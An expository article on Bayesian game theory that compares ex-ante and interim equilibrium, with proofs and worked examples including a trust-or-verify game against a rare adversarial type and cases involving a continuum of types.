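# Ex-Ante and Interim Equilibrium When a Player May Rarely Be Adversarial

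## What do "ex ante" and "interim" mean in a game with hidden types?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what one party gets depends on what other parties do. A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers measuring how much each player likes the result of each combination of actions. A strategy is a *best reply* if no other strategy would earn its player a higher expected payoff, given what the others are doing. Strategies form a *Nash equilibrium* when each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'.

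In a Bayesian game, players have private information. A player's *type* is everything the player knows that is not common knowledge, including its goals and its beliefs about the others. The other players do not see this type and know only how probable each type is. For instance, the buyer of a used car has to decide how closely to inspect it without knowing whether the seller is honest or a cheat.

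*Ex ante*, before a player learns its own type, a strategy is good if it does well on average over all the types the player might have. At the *interim* stage, the player knows its own type but not the other players' types, and each type's action has to be good for that type. In many games, the two criteria select the same equilibria. They can differ when a type has probability zero, because the ex ante average ignores that type's action. If a rare type has positive probability, the average counts it but gives it little weight. Both facts matter when a player might have a hostile type that is very rare.

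### Harsanyi's lottery

Until the 1960s, game theory dealt almost entirely with games in which all the players know the rules, including one another's payoffs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered this a serious gap because people in real economic, political and military situations often know much less. He attributed the lack of progress to an infinite regress.

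Harsanyi's own example is two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs, because those costs affect firm 2's price. But firm 2's price also depends on what firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs. So firm 1 needs a belief about firm 2's belief, then a belief about what firm 2 believes about firm 1's belief, and the sequence has no natural stopping point. Each level after the first is a probability distribution over the probability distributions of the level below. The number of beliefs also grows with the number of players, and in a ten-player game each player needs 81 second-order beliefs. Harsanyi acknowledged that Robert Aumann had shown how to define such distributions rigorously, but he expected any model built on them to remain too cumbersome to use.

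His solution was to start the game with a lottery. In the price example, the lottery settles each firm's costs and finances, and how much each firm finds out about its rival. Both firms know the probabilities of all the possible results, but each sees only the part that concerns itself, which is its type. To work out what it believes about firm 2, firm 1 keeps the lottery results that fit what it has seen and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one. Firm 2 does the same with the same lottery, so firm 1 can also compute what each possible type of firm 2 believes, and so on for beliefs about beliefs. One probability distribution therefore determines the whole tower of beliefs, and nobody has to write the tower down. *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* (Battigalli, 2023) gives the recursion that derives the tower from a single type, level by level. The result is a game with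 known rules and a chance move whose outcome is partly hidden, as in poker, and game theorists already knew how to analyse such games.

The probability distribution behind the lottery is the *prior*. Brown University's *Bayesian Games* (2025) notes that a shared prior is a strong assumption, because two players' beliefs can then differ only if they have received different information. Harsanyi did not think every real situation would satisfy this assumption, and he devoted a later part of the work to players whose beliefs fit no single lottery.

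The ex-ante stage is odd because a firm does not exist for a while without costs and then discover them. Harsanyi called the assumption of such a stage unrealistic, since it seems to imply that a player exists for some period, "however short", before it knows its own type. Battigalli treats the moment before the lottery as a metaphor, in which equilibrium analysis proceeds as if players had once been ignorant of their types. Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi a version that avoids this assumption. Every type is a separate player that chooses its own strategy, and a lottery then picks one type per role to actually play. If one role has two possible types and the other has three, Selten's game has five players.

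Sometimes the ex-ante stage is real, though. *Bayesian Games* (Endriss, 2024) gives the example of someone who makes a conditional plan before collecting information. Anyone who writes instructions for a situation that has not yet arisen is in that position and should maximise the average payoff over types. Selten's picture seems more natural for a firm that has always known its own costs.

### Three stages and three kinds of equilibrium

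Each player *i* has a set of actions, a set of possible types *tᵢ* and a payoff function *uᵢ*. The list *t* contains everyone's types, *t₋ᵢ* contains the types of everyone except *i*, and *p(t)* is the prior probability of *t*. Each player's payoff may depend on everyone's actions and types.

A strategy *sᵢ* is a plan that specifies an action for each type player *i* might have. With two types and two actions, there are four such plans. The plan must cover even the types a player knows it does not have, because the other players don't know its type and their best choices depend on what each possible type would do.

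Here *s(t)* denotes the actions that the plans prescribe when the types are *t*. Player *i*'s expected payoff at each stage is as follows.

| Stage | What player *i* knows | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | nobody's type | Σ *p(t)* · *uᵢ(s(t), t)*, summed over all *t* |
| Interim | its own type *tᵢ* | Σ *p(t₋ᵢ given tᵢ)* · *uᵢ(s(t), t)*, summed over all *t₋ᵢ* |
| Ex post | everyone's type | *uᵢ(s(t), t)* |

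*Richer Representations*, a textbook chapter (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2010), illustrates the difference with a small game. Each of two players has type H or type L, with equal probability, and names a letter. A player who correctly names the other's type earns 10 if the two types match and 2 if they differ. A player who names the wrong letter earns nothing.

Under the plan "name your own type", type H names H, is right half the time and earns 10 when right, so its interim expected payoff is 5. Type L also expects 5, so the ex-ante payoff is 5. Under the plan "always name H", type H still expects 5, but type L earns 2 half the time, so its interim expected payoff is 1. The ex-ante payoff falls to 3, the average of 5 and 1. The second plan is therefore worse ex ante, but a player who already knows that it has type H expects the same payoff from both plans, because they differ only in what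 they prescribe for type L.

Each stage has its own notion of equilibrium.

- In an **ex-ante Nash equilibrium**, no player can raise its ex-ante expected payoff by switching to another plan while the others keep theirs.
- In an **interim Bayesian equilibrium**, every type of every player, including types of probability zero, takes an action that maximises its interim expected payoff, given what that type believes and what the others' plans are.
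- In an **ex-post equilibrium**, each player's action remains a best reply to the others' plans whatever the others' types turn out to be.

Harsanyi observed that a player who maximises its ex-ante payoff also maximises the interim payoff of each of its types, except possibly types that occur with probability zero. Bayes' rule calculates a type's beliefs about the others by dividing the joint probability of the types by the probability of that one type. For a type of probability zero, this gives zero over zero, and Harsanyi noted that the formula then loses its clear meaning. Battigalli avoids the problem by admitting only types with positive prior probability. For an interim definition to cover probability-zero types as well, whoever describes the game has to supply a belief for each of them.

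The interim condition has to hold for all types at once, with each type replying to the other players' complete plans. Shoham and Leyton-Brown warn against looking for an interim equilibrium by fixing one type and solving the game as that type sees it. The other player does not know which type has come up and would compute different expected payoffs, so that type's payoff table is not a game that both players know they are playing.

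In the naming game, the plan "name your own type" passes the ex-ante and interim tests but fails the ex-post one, because a player of type H who learned that the other has type L would rather name L and get a payoff of 2. In an ex-post equilibrium, no player would want to change their action if they learned the others' types, though they need not actually learn them. This condition must hold for every combination of types, so it does not depend on the prior, which gives the concept some appeal as a safety standard. However, an ex-post equilibrium may not exist. In an example from Brown University, only one action is acceptable for player 2 when player 1 has type T, only the opposite action is acceptable when player 1 has type B, and player 2 cannot see player 1's type.

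The stage also matters for efficiency. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) compare six definitions of "efficient", which differ in the stage at which they measure people's welfare and in whether they account for people's incentives. In one of their examples, a rule is efficient given those incentives, but the people subject to it may unanimously reject it.

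### Whose type does a player know at the interim stage?

*Analyzing Bayesian Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, defines the interim stage as the one at which a player knows its own type but not the other players' types. If types are correlated, a player may learn something about the others' types from its own, but it learns nothing else about them at this stage.

Machine learning researchers sometimes use these terms differently. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, study teams of artificial agents that learn by trial and reward, where a teammate may malfunction or fall under an attacker's control. They call a policy "ex ante" if it is best given the prior over the teammates' types, and "ex interim" if it is best given what the agent believes about its teammates after its observations so far in the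 episode. This distinction is sensible, but it concerns how much an agent has learned about *others* during play. In Harsanyi's framework, an agent that knows its own type is already at the interim stage, even if it has only the prior to go on about everyone else.

In an interim equilibrium, the agent's action is best against the mixture of counterparts it believes it might be facing, and the adversary's action is best for the adversary. This does not guarantee that the agent responds well to an adversary whenever it meets one. A reader who applied Li and colleagues' usage to the theorems on interim equilibrium would wrongly conclude that it does.

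### Adversaries with goals and adversaries with fixed behaviour

An adversarial type is a counterpart that gains from harming the agent. It chooses the action that best serves its own payoffs, so it may hold back if it expects to get caught. A counterpart can also do harm without having any goal. For example, a broken robot that drives into its teammates will keep doing so whatever they do. A type that follows a fixed rule like this is usually called a *behavioural type*, as opposed to a *payoff type*.

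Li and colleagues consider both random actions caused by hardware or software errors and the actions of an attacker who has taken control of an agent, but they build their model around the attacker. In each episode, every agent receives a type, 0 for cooperative or 1 for adversarial, and an adversarial policy replaces the actions of any agent of type 1. This policy is the one that harms the team most. Once the team's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary learning problem in which the team is part of the environment, and its solution is the most harmful attack.

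Formally, the two kinds are more alike than they look. Harsanyi showed that a strategy unavailable to a player can be treated as one that is available but never used, because it always brings an extremely low payoff. Endriss, for example, adds an action M with a payoff of −100 to a player's options. A counterpart that always attacks can likewise be treated as a payoff type that gets an extremely low payoff from doing anything else. This does not work directly for random behaviour. A player's expected payoff from mixing two actions is a weighted average of the payoffs from each, so no payoffs can make a fifty-fifty mixture strictly better than both actions. A machine that acts at random has to be modelled as several types, one for each action, with the lottery drawing each type as often as the machine takes that action.

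The chance of an attack by a behavioural type is fixed, so the agent only has to decide whether guarding against it is worthwhile. With a payoff type, the chance of an attack depends on what the attacker expects the agent to do. Equilibrium conditions restrict how a payoff type plays, but they cannot change the conduct of a behavioural type, which is part of the description of the game.

### The trust-or-verify game

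A simple game illustrates these ideas. An agent deals once with a counterpart and chooses either Trust or Verify. The counterpart is cooperative with probability 1 − ε and adversarial with probability ε. The cooperative type always behaves well. The adversarial type chooses either Attack or Wait, and waiting looks just like good behaviour. The two sides choose at the same time, and both know ε.

In the table the agent's payoff comes first, followed by the adversarial type's where that type is present.

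| | Cooperative type behaves well | Adversarial type waits | Adversarial type attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent trusts** | 10 | 10, 0 | −500, 5 |
| **Agent verifies** | 9 | 9, 0 | −1, −1 |

Verifying costs the agent 1 point if no attack comes and saves it 499 points if one does. The adversary's stakes are much smaller. It gains 5 from attacking an agent that trusts, loses 1 from attacking an agent that verifies, and can always have 0 by waiting. So it is a payoff type, and a milder one than the attacker in Li and colleagues' model, which does as much damage as it can: this adversary would sooner do nothing than attack an agent that is checking. The cooperative type is behavioural and needs no payoffs. (A reader who prefers payoff types throughout can give it a ruinous payoff for attacking.)

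The agent has only one type, so it has nothing to learn about itself. Its ex-ante and interim expected payoffs are therefore equal, and the two standards coincide for it. The counterpart has two types, so any difference between the standards must come from the counterpart. Ex ante, the counterpart's plan covers both types, and the adversarial type's payoffs have weight ε in its expected payoff. At the interim stage, the adversarial type knows its type and gives its own payoffs full weight.

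At the ex-post stage, the agent would know which type it faces, but not necessarily what its counterpart will do next. An agent certain that its counterpart is adversarial would still have to judge whether the counterpart will attack or wait.

The game also makes sense at ε = 0. The adversarial type is still on the list of types, and the interim definition still applies to it. Because the agent has only one type, the adversarial type is certain which type it faces, even though its own probability is zero.

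## When do the two equilibria coincide, and why?

In a game with finitely many types, the ex-ante Nash equilibria and the interim Bayesian equilibria are the same strategy profiles if three conditions hold: every type has positive probability, players rank plans by expected payoff, and a player can change its action at one type without changing it at any other. If even one type has probability zero, the two sets of equilibria can differ. Most textbook games meet all three conditions, which is why many authors use one name for both equilibria.

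### The theorem and its proof

Let *Uᵢ(s)* be player *i*'s ex-ante expected payoff when everyone follows profile *s*. Let *Uᵢ(s given tᵢ)* be the interim expected payoff of player *i*'s type *tᵢ*, and let *p(tᵢ)* be that type's prior probability.

**Theorem.** Suppose each player has finitely many types, evaluates plans by expected payoff, and can choose a plan that assigns any of its actions to any of its types. If *p(tᵢ)* > 0 for every type *tᵢ* of every player *i*, then a profile is an ex-ante Nash equilibrium exactly when it is an interim Bayesian equilibrium.

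Both halves of the proof use the same identity:

*Uᵢ(s)* = Σ *p(tᵢ)* · *Uᵢ(s given tᵢ)*, summed over player *i*'s own types.

Player *i*'s ex-ante payoff is the average of their interim payoffs, weighted by how likely each type is. Endriss leaves the proof as an exercise. The probability of a full list of types, *p(t)*, equals *p(tᵢ)* times *p(t₋ᵢ given tᵢ)*. If we substitute this product into the ex-ante sum and group the terms by player *i*'s own type, each group adds up to *p(tᵢ)* times that type's interim payoff.

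Every interim equilibrium is also an ex-ante equilibrium. Suppose *s* is an interim equilibrium and player *i* considers another plan. At each type *tᵢ*, the new plan's action earns no more than the old one, because the old action was already a best reply for that type. If we multiply each of these inequalities by *p(tᵢ)* and add them up, the identity shows that the two sums are the ex-ante payoffs of the two plans. The new plan therefore earns no more ex ante.

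*From ex ante to interim.* Suppose *s* is not an interim equilibrium. Then some type *tᵢ* could gain *g* > 0 by switching to a different action. Let player *i* make that switch at *tᵢ* and keep the rest of the plan unchanged. Only the term for *tᵢ* in the identity changes, so the player's ex-ante payoff rises by *p(tᵢ)* · *g*. This is positive because *p(tᵢ)* is positive, so *s* is not an ex-ante Nash equilibrium either.

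The two directions need different assumptions.

| Assumption | Interim to ex ante | Ex ante to interim |
|---|---|---|
| Players rank plans by expected payoff | needed, to add up the inequalities | needed, so that the other types' terms cancel |
| A plan may assign any action to any type | not needed | needed, so that the improved plan is available |
| Every type has positive probability | not needed | needed, so that *p(tᵢ)* · *g* is positive |

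An interim equilibrium is therefore an ex-ante equilibrium even when some types have probability zero, since a weak inequality still holds when multiplied by zero. This remains true when the available plans are limited, because limits only remove possible deviations. The converse can fail with a continuum of types, because each single type then usually has probability zero. It can also fail under some measures of risk, which do not average over types in this way, or when an agent with a restricted set of policies cannot change its behaviour at one type alone.

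The theorem requires neither a shared prior nor a finite number of actions. The proof deals with one player at a time, so each player can average using its own probabilities, provided its types' beliefs follow from them. If players randomise, the same argument applies with each type choosing a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action.

Harsanyi proved a version of this result in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II* (1968). He showed that every Nash equilibrium of the game with the lottery yields a Bayesian equilibrium of the original game, and vice versa. This made the lottery useful in practice, because anyone who could find Nash equilibria could now also solve games with hidden types.

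### A worked example

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Games with Incomplete Information* describes a game between a firm and a worker. The firm decides whether to hire without knowing the worker's ability, which is high with probability 3/4 in the version used here. The worker knows their ability and chooses whether to work or shirk. If the firm does not hire, both get 0. If it does, a high-ability worker gets 2 from working and 1 from shirking, while a low-ability worker gets 1 from working and 2 from shirking.

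Suppose the firm hires. The worker then has four possible plans.

| Worker's plan | Payoff if high ability | Payoff if low ability | Ex-ante payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always work | 2 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Work if high, shirk if low | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shirk if high, work if low | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always shirk | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |

The second plan has the highest average payoff and is the only one that neither type wants to change. Under "always work", the low-ability type could gain 1 by shirking. That type has probability 1/4, so the change raises the ex-ante payoff by 1/4, from 1.75 to 2.

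For this to be an equilibrium, the firm must also be willing to hire. It gets 1 from hiring a worker who works and −1 from hiring a low-ability worker who shirks, so its expected payoff from hiring is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, which is more than the 0 it would get from not hiring.

The table also helps to find a mistake in a published proof. Brown University's notes give a proof that the two equilibria are equivalent, without requiring every type to have positive probability. The proof correctly writes the ex-ante payoff as an average of interim payoffs, but then moves the interim payoff outside the average as if it were a constant. That step is valid only if all types have the same interim payoff, and under "always work" one type gets 2 and the other gets 1.

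That step is invalid because a plan with a higher average payoff can be worse for some types. For example, "always work" has a higher average than "always shirk", but the low-ability worker prefers "always shirk". Comparing the averages of two plans shows which is better for a particular type only if the plans differ at that type alone. The theorem still holds because an ex-ante equilibrium plan must do at least as well on average as every alternative, including those that change only one type's action. Even this corrected argument fails for a type with probability zero.

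### What goes wrong at probability zero

If *p(tᵢ)* is zero, then *p(tᵢ)* · *g* is also zero, however large the gain *g* is. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, a type that never occurs may therefore take any action in a Nash equilibrium, since its action does not affect the player's expected payoff. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the interim kind, still requires that type to play a best reply.

In the trust-or-verify game with ε = 0, the profile in which the agent trusts and the adversarial type waits is an ex-ante Nash equilibrium but not an interim equilibrium. The agent gets 10 by trusting and would get only 9 by verifying. The adversarial type has zero weight in the counterpart's ex-ante payoff, so switching that type from Wait to Attack changes the payoff by 0 × 5 = 0. Neither player can therefore raise its ex-ante payoff. But the adversarial type itself gets 0 by waiting and would get 5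 by attacking an agent that trusts, so waiting is not optimal for that type at the interim stage.

At ε = 0, the adversarial type can do anything in an ex-ante equilibrium, as long as the agent trusts. In the only interim equilibrium, the agent trusts and the adversarial type attacks.

Now let ε be 0.001. In the profile where the adversarial type waits, switching to attacking raises the counterpart's ex-ante payoff by 0.001 × 5 = 0.005. An exact equilibrium allows no gain, however small, so this profile is no longer an ex-ante or interim equilibrium. Approximate equilibrium tolerates small gains. The profile where the adversarial type attacks is still an equilibrium, since the agent expects 9.49 from trusting and 8.99 from verifying.

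Rounding a small probability down to zero can therefore be risky. Someone who did this and then chose the ex-ante equilibrium in which the adversary waits would predict that attacks never happen, but in the game with ε = 0.001, the adversarial type attacks every time it appears.

If the adversarial type has probability zero, the difference between the two equilibria doesn't affect anything that can happen, at least in a finite game with a shared prior. Every type that can occur assigns probability zero to any type whose prior probability is zero, so the latter's action doesn't change the former's expected payoff. We can therefore turn any ex-ante equilibrium into an interim equilibrium by changing only the actions of zero-probability types.

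The replacements must be best replies, including to one another if several types have probability zero. *Bayesian Equilibrium Existence Proof* treats each type as a separate player and applies Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium, possibly with randomised actions. Applying the same method only to the types of probability zero, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed, shows that suitable replacements exist and turns the ex-ante equilibrium into an interim one. In the trust-or-verify game, this changes Wait to Attack, and the agent still gets 10.

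Many textbooks rule out types of probability zero from the start. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, defines a Bayesian game so that every signal a player might receive, which plays the role of a type, has positive prior probability. Under this definition, the trust-or-verify game at ε = 0 is not a Bayesian game unless one deletes the adversarial type or gives the counterpart its own prior. Osborne's definition is consistent with MIT OpenCourseWare's treatment of the exception because they cover different sets of games.

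Some unreasonable behaviour can remain even when every type has positive probability. In an example from Battigalli's (2026) *Multistage Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, player 1 has two types and moves first, either ending the game or passing the move to player 2. If both types end the game, player 1 gets 1 on average. If one of the types passed instead, this average would rise to 1.5 with player 2's better reply, *u*, but fall to 0.5 with *d*.

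Player 2 can deter player 1 by planning *d*, although *d* would hurt player 2 too if it had to move. Both types of player 1 end the game, so player 2 gets 2.5 whatever it plans. Ex-ante and interim equilibrium both allow this, even though every type is possible. The event with probability zero is now a move in the game, and the theorem concerns only the probabilities of types.

### Why a type that never occurs needs its own beliefs

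A type's best reply depends on its beliefs about the other players. The prior does not determine these beliefs for a type of probability zero, so defining an interim equilibrium requires specifying them separately.

This causes no trouble in the trust-or-verify game, because the agent has only one type and the adversary knows what it is. Suppose instead that the agent can be either careful, in which case it always verifies, or ordinary, in which case it chooses freely. At ε = 0 the ordinary agent trusts, since trusting earns 10 and verifying earns 9. The adversary can't see which type of agent it faces.

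If the adversarial type thinks that half of the agents it meets are careful, it expects 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 from attacking, so it attacks. If it thinks nine in ten are careful, it expects 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4, so it waits. Both beliefs are compatible with a prior in which the adversarial type has probability zero and half of all agents are careful.

Starting with a small positive ε and letting it shrink does not settle what the adversarial type believes. Adversaries might meet careful and ordinary agents equally often, or they might meet careful agents nine times out of ten, perhaps because careful agents work where adversaries are more common. As ε goes to zero, both priors approach the same limit, but the adversary's belief that it faces a careful agent stays at one half in the first case and nine tenths in the second. The description of the game therefore has to specify this belief,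 and the interim equilibrium can depend on it.

### Which probabilities can change without changing the equilibrium?

The interim condition for type *tᵢ* depends on that type's beliefs about the others, *p(t₋ᵢ given tᵢ)*, but not on *p(tᵢ)*. Each type maximises its own payoff, however likely that type was to occur. Changing the weights on a player's own types in the ex-ante average therefore does not change the equilibrium.

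Battigalli makes this precise. Take the beliefs of each of player *i*'s types as given, and choose any positive weights *λᵢ(tᵢ)* that add up to one. Then

*Pᵢ(t)* = *λᵢ(tᵢ)* · *pᵢ(t₋ᵢ given tᵢ)*

is a valid prior for player *i*, and it produces exactly the beliefs that one started with. For every choice of positive weights, the Nash equilibria of the ex-ante game are the same interim equilibria. The existence proof that treats each type as a separate player works for the same reason, since it uses the beliefs of each type and never the probability of the type itself.

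This gives another way to handle the trust-or-verify game at ε = 0. The agent remains certain that its counterpart is cooperative, but the counterpart computes its own ex-ante payoff with a weight of, say, one half on the adversarial type. Against an agent that trusts, attacking then raises the counterpart's ex-ante payoff by 2.5, so waiting is no longer part of an ex-ante equilibrium. The agent still trusts because its beliefs have not changed. The two kinds of equilibrium now coincide, but the players no longer share a prior.

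Raising ε, the agent's probability that its counterpart is adversarial, does change the game, because ε enters the agent's expected payoff. Suppose the adversarial type always attacks. At ε = 0.001 the agent prefers to trust, as before. At ε = 0.01 trusting yields 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9 and verifying yields 8.9, so the agent prefers to verify. Someone computing an equilibrium numerically can therefore draw the adversarial type half the time when searching for the *adversary's* best reply, but when searching for the agent's, they must draw it with probability ε or reweight the average to correct for oversampling.

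The same contrast appears in a standard model of two competing firms, which Osborne sets out. Each firm chooses how much to produce. Firm 2 knows whether its unit cost is low or high, but firm 1 knows only the probability θ that firm 2's cost is low. θ appears in firm 1's expected profit but not in the profit that each type of firm 2 maximises.

Suppose the price equals 14 minus total output, firm 1 has a unit cost of 2, and firm 2's unit cost is either 1 or 4. If θ, the probability that firm 2's cost is low, is 2/3, then in equilibrium firm 1 produces 4 units, and firm 2 produces 4.5 units when its cost is low and 3 when it is high. If θ falls to 1/6, firm 1 expects a weaker rival and raises its output to 4.5, and firm 2 lowers its output to 4.25 or 2.75. Firm 2 knows its own cost, so θ affects its output only by changing firm 1's output.

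If the players must share a prior, there is usually no room to reweight one player's types while holding everyone's beliefs fixed. Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968) shows that when a shared prior exists, it is essentially unique. An example with correlated types from MIT OpenCourseWare makes it easy to see why. Each of two players has type A or type B, with these probabilities:

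| | Player 2 has type A | Player 2 has type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 has type A** | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Player 1 has type B** | 0 | 1/3 |

Type A of player 1 considers the two types of player 2 equally likely, so the two entries in the first row must be equal. Type B of player 2 considers the two types of player 1 equally likely, so the two entries in the second column must be equal. Type B of player 1 is certain that player 2 also has type B, so the remaining entry is zero. The three positive entries are therefore equal and add up to one, so each is 1/3, and this is the only prior consistent with these beliefs.

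Now suppose player 1's type A gets a weight of 0.9 and type B a weight of 0.1, with player 1's beliefs unchanged. The first row becomes 0.45 and 0.45, and the second becomes 0 and 0.1. This prior works for player 1's own average, but as a shared prior it would change player 2's beliefs. Player 2's type B would now think that player 1 has type A with probability 0.45/0.55, or about 82%, instead of 50%. The types in a shared prior can be reweighted without changing anyone's beliefs only when they fall into separate groups and no type thinks that it could be facing someone from another group.

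### Binding agreements

Harsanyi thought the ex-ante game could be a poor description of the situation even where the equilibria coincide. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II*, he discusses the ex-ante game's *normal form*, the table that lists every player's complete plans and the expected payoffs from each combination. He considered it very useful for finding equilibria but "highly unsatisfactory" in many cases as a picture of the game. He demonstrated the problem with a numerical example of a cooperative game, in which players can make binding agreements.

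Harsanyi attributed the problem to when players commit themselves. The normal form describes a game with "immediate commitment", as if players made binding choices before the lottery that assigns their types. A game with hidden types has "delayed commitment", because players already know their own types when they negotiate, and each type decides for itself whether to sign an agreement.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the firm and the worker can sign a contract that requires the worker to work and to hand over 1.5 of its payoff to the firm. If either side refuses, there is no job and both get 0. The contract gives a high-ability worker 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and a low-ability worker 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The average is 3/4 × 0.5 − 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a worker who had to decide before learning its ability would sign, but one who already knew its ability was low would refuse.

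The contract is worth 2.5 to the firm whenever the worker signs. With immediate commitment, the firm gets 2.5 for certain. With delayed commitment, only high-ability workers sign, so the firm expects 3/4 × 2.5 = 1.875. A bargaining theory based only on ex-ante payoffs would count 2.5 as available to the firm, even though low-ability workers who knew their ability would refuse the contract.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that a player can choose separately at each type. A binding signature before the lottery violates that assumption because it forces both types to accept the same contract. If the worker can instead plan to sign when its ability is high and refuse when it is low, that plan gives it 3/4 × 0.5 = 0.375 ex ante, which is better than signing in both cases, and the ex-ante and interim choices agree again.

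## Where does the equivalence fail although every type is possible?

Even when every type is possible, ex-ante and interim equilibrium can differ if there is a continuum of types, the players have no prior, a player ranks plans by something other than expected payoff, or a player cannot change its action at one type alone. Each of these conditions breaks a different step in the proof of the finite theorem. In that proof, if a type could gain *g* from another action, changing the plan at that type only raised the ex-ante payoff by *p(tᵢ)* · *g*.

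### A continuum of types

Prices, costs and dates can take any value in a range, so many economic models have a continuum of types. Full support then means that every open set of types has positive probability, but a single type usually has probability zero. The last step of the proof fails because *p(tᵢ)* · *g* is zero.

Suppose that in the trust-or-verify game the lottery draws the adversary's prize for a successful attack, *x*, uniformly between 4 and 6 instead of fixing it at 5. The agent trusts, so every adversary should attack. If only the adversary with *x* = 5 exactly waits, that type gives up 5, but the counterpart's ex-ante payoff stays the same because that type has probability zero. If all adversaries with *x* between 4.9 and 5.1 wait, a tenth of adversaries wait, and at ε = 0.001 the ex-ante payoff falls by 0.001 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.0005. The ex-ante condition therefore rules out the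 second plan but not the first.

In general, an ex-ante equilibrium is an interim equilibrium at *almost every* type, meaning that the types that could gain by deviating have a combined probability of zero. If types with combined probability *w* could each gain at least *r*, the player could change its plan at all of them and raise its ex-ante payoff by at least *w* · *r*. In equilibrium no such gain is possible, so *w* must be zero for every positive *r*.

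Continuity can extend the equivalence to every type. Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, prove a version in which players choose only continuous plans, so that similar types take similar actions. For example, adversaries might choose an intensity of attack between 0 and 1. If the adversary with *x* = 5 mistakenly chooses 0, adversaries with *x* close to 5 must choose intensities close to 0, and they could gain by attacking harder. Together, these nearby types have positive probability, so the mistake now lowers the ex-ante payoff.

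Tao and Xu's proof relies on the continuity of the payoffs, but it also seems to need beliefs to vary continuously with the type. They introduce that condition only later, for their existence theorem. Without it, a single type could have very different beliefs from nearby types and prefer a different action even though none of them did.

### Games without approximate equilibria

A continuum of types can also leave a game with no equilibrium, even an approximate one. In an ex-ante δ-equilibrium, no player can raise its ex-ante payoff by more than δ. In an interim δ-equilibrium, the types that can gain more than δ have combined probability zero. The literature usually calls these Harsanyi and Bayesian ε-equilibria, respectively. Every interim δ-equilibrium is also an ex-ante one. The converse fails because an ex-ante δ-equilibrium permits a gain of *B* at types whose combined probability is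 at most δ/*B*, as Simon and Tomkowicz (2017) note in *A Bayesian Game without ε-equilibria*.

A player's ex-ante payoff is an average, which is defined only if the player's plan is *measurable*. This roughly means that each action has a well-defined probability. Some plans are not measurable when there is a continuum of types, although all are when there are finitely many. Robert Simon published a three-player game in 2003 that has many interim equilibria, none of them measurable. In his game, the possible states of the world fall into countable families, each of probability zero, and the players always have common knowledge of which family they are in. Each family is a small game with its own equilibrium, but no measurable plan combines these equilibria into one for the whole game.

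Hellman and Levy (2021), in *Equilibria existence in Bayesian games*, illustrate this kind of structure with a circle. Two points belong to the same family if one can be reached from the other in steps of a fixed length that is an irrational fraction of the circumference. Suppose we pick one point from each family. Rotating the set of chosen points by every whole number of steps, in both directions, gives infinitely many copies that never overlap and together cover the circle. If the set were measurable, all the copies would have the same probability, and these probabilities would add up to one. But infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity, so the set cannot be measurable.

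A game can have an approximate equilibrium at the ex-ante stage but no measurable one at the interim stage. *A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria* (Hellman, 2014) describes a game with no measurable interim δ-equilibrium for small enough δ. According to Hellman and Levy, this two-player game has an ex-ante δ-equilibrium for every positive δ.

Simon and Tomkowicz explain such cases with "a kind of firewall", a very improbable set of types at which players may act foolishly. On the circle, we can use a short arc as the firewall. Every family enters the arc again and again, so the arc cuts each family into finite stretches. We can solve each stretch separately and leave any mismatches between neighbouring stretches in or near the arc. If the arc is short enough, even large mistakes there reduce ex ante payoffs only slightly, but the types that make them still fail the interim test.

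Hellman and Levy extend this to games in which each type considers at most countably many states possible and the families can be built as a limit of finite ones. These games always have ex-ante δ-equilibria but may lack interim ones. If each type considers only finitely many states possible, the players can even play exact best replies outside a set of states with probability less than δ.

In Simon and Tomkowicz's own game, no firewall works. The game has three players and no ex-ante δ-equilibrium for any δ up to 1/1000, although it has non-measurable interim equilibria. Each state consists of a colour, red or green, and an infinite collection of fair coin flips. The payoffs give one player an incentive to match its action at each state to the combined parity of one coin flip and its own actions at two other states. Those actions depend in turn on further flips and states, without end.

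The proof first shows that any approximate equilibrium must nearly satisfy this rule. If δ is 1/1000, the player gives both actions a probability above 1/20 at fewer than 16 states in 10,000, and the parity rule holds at all but 4 states in 1,000. But the parity also depends on later flips, so both actions remain about equally likely in most cases when only finitely many flips are known. This is impossible for a measurable plan, because a large enough finite number of flips must predict its action almost perfectly at most states.

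The payoffs in this game are in the hundreds and thousands, so the result rules out only very accurate approximations. Still, it shows that letting improbable types play badly does not always rescue ex-ante equilibrium.

Allowing non-measurable plans doesn't solve the problem either. *A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria* also contains a game that has no equilibrium, measurable or not. Hellman and Levy, in *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, describe how to construct such games by adding a player whose payoff is an average over the others' actions. If the others' plans are not measurable, this player has no well-defined payoff to maximise.

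### Nested information

These examples rely on each player not knowing something that another player knows. Information is *nested* if the players can be ranked so that each knows the types of everyone below them. For example, a manager might know everything that her deputy knows, and the deputy everything that the clerk knows. Jacobovic, Levy and Solan (2026) prove in *Bayesian games with nested information* that every such game with finitely many actions and bounded payoffs has an exact, measurable interim equilibrium. The type spaces can be very general, and may include a continuum of types.

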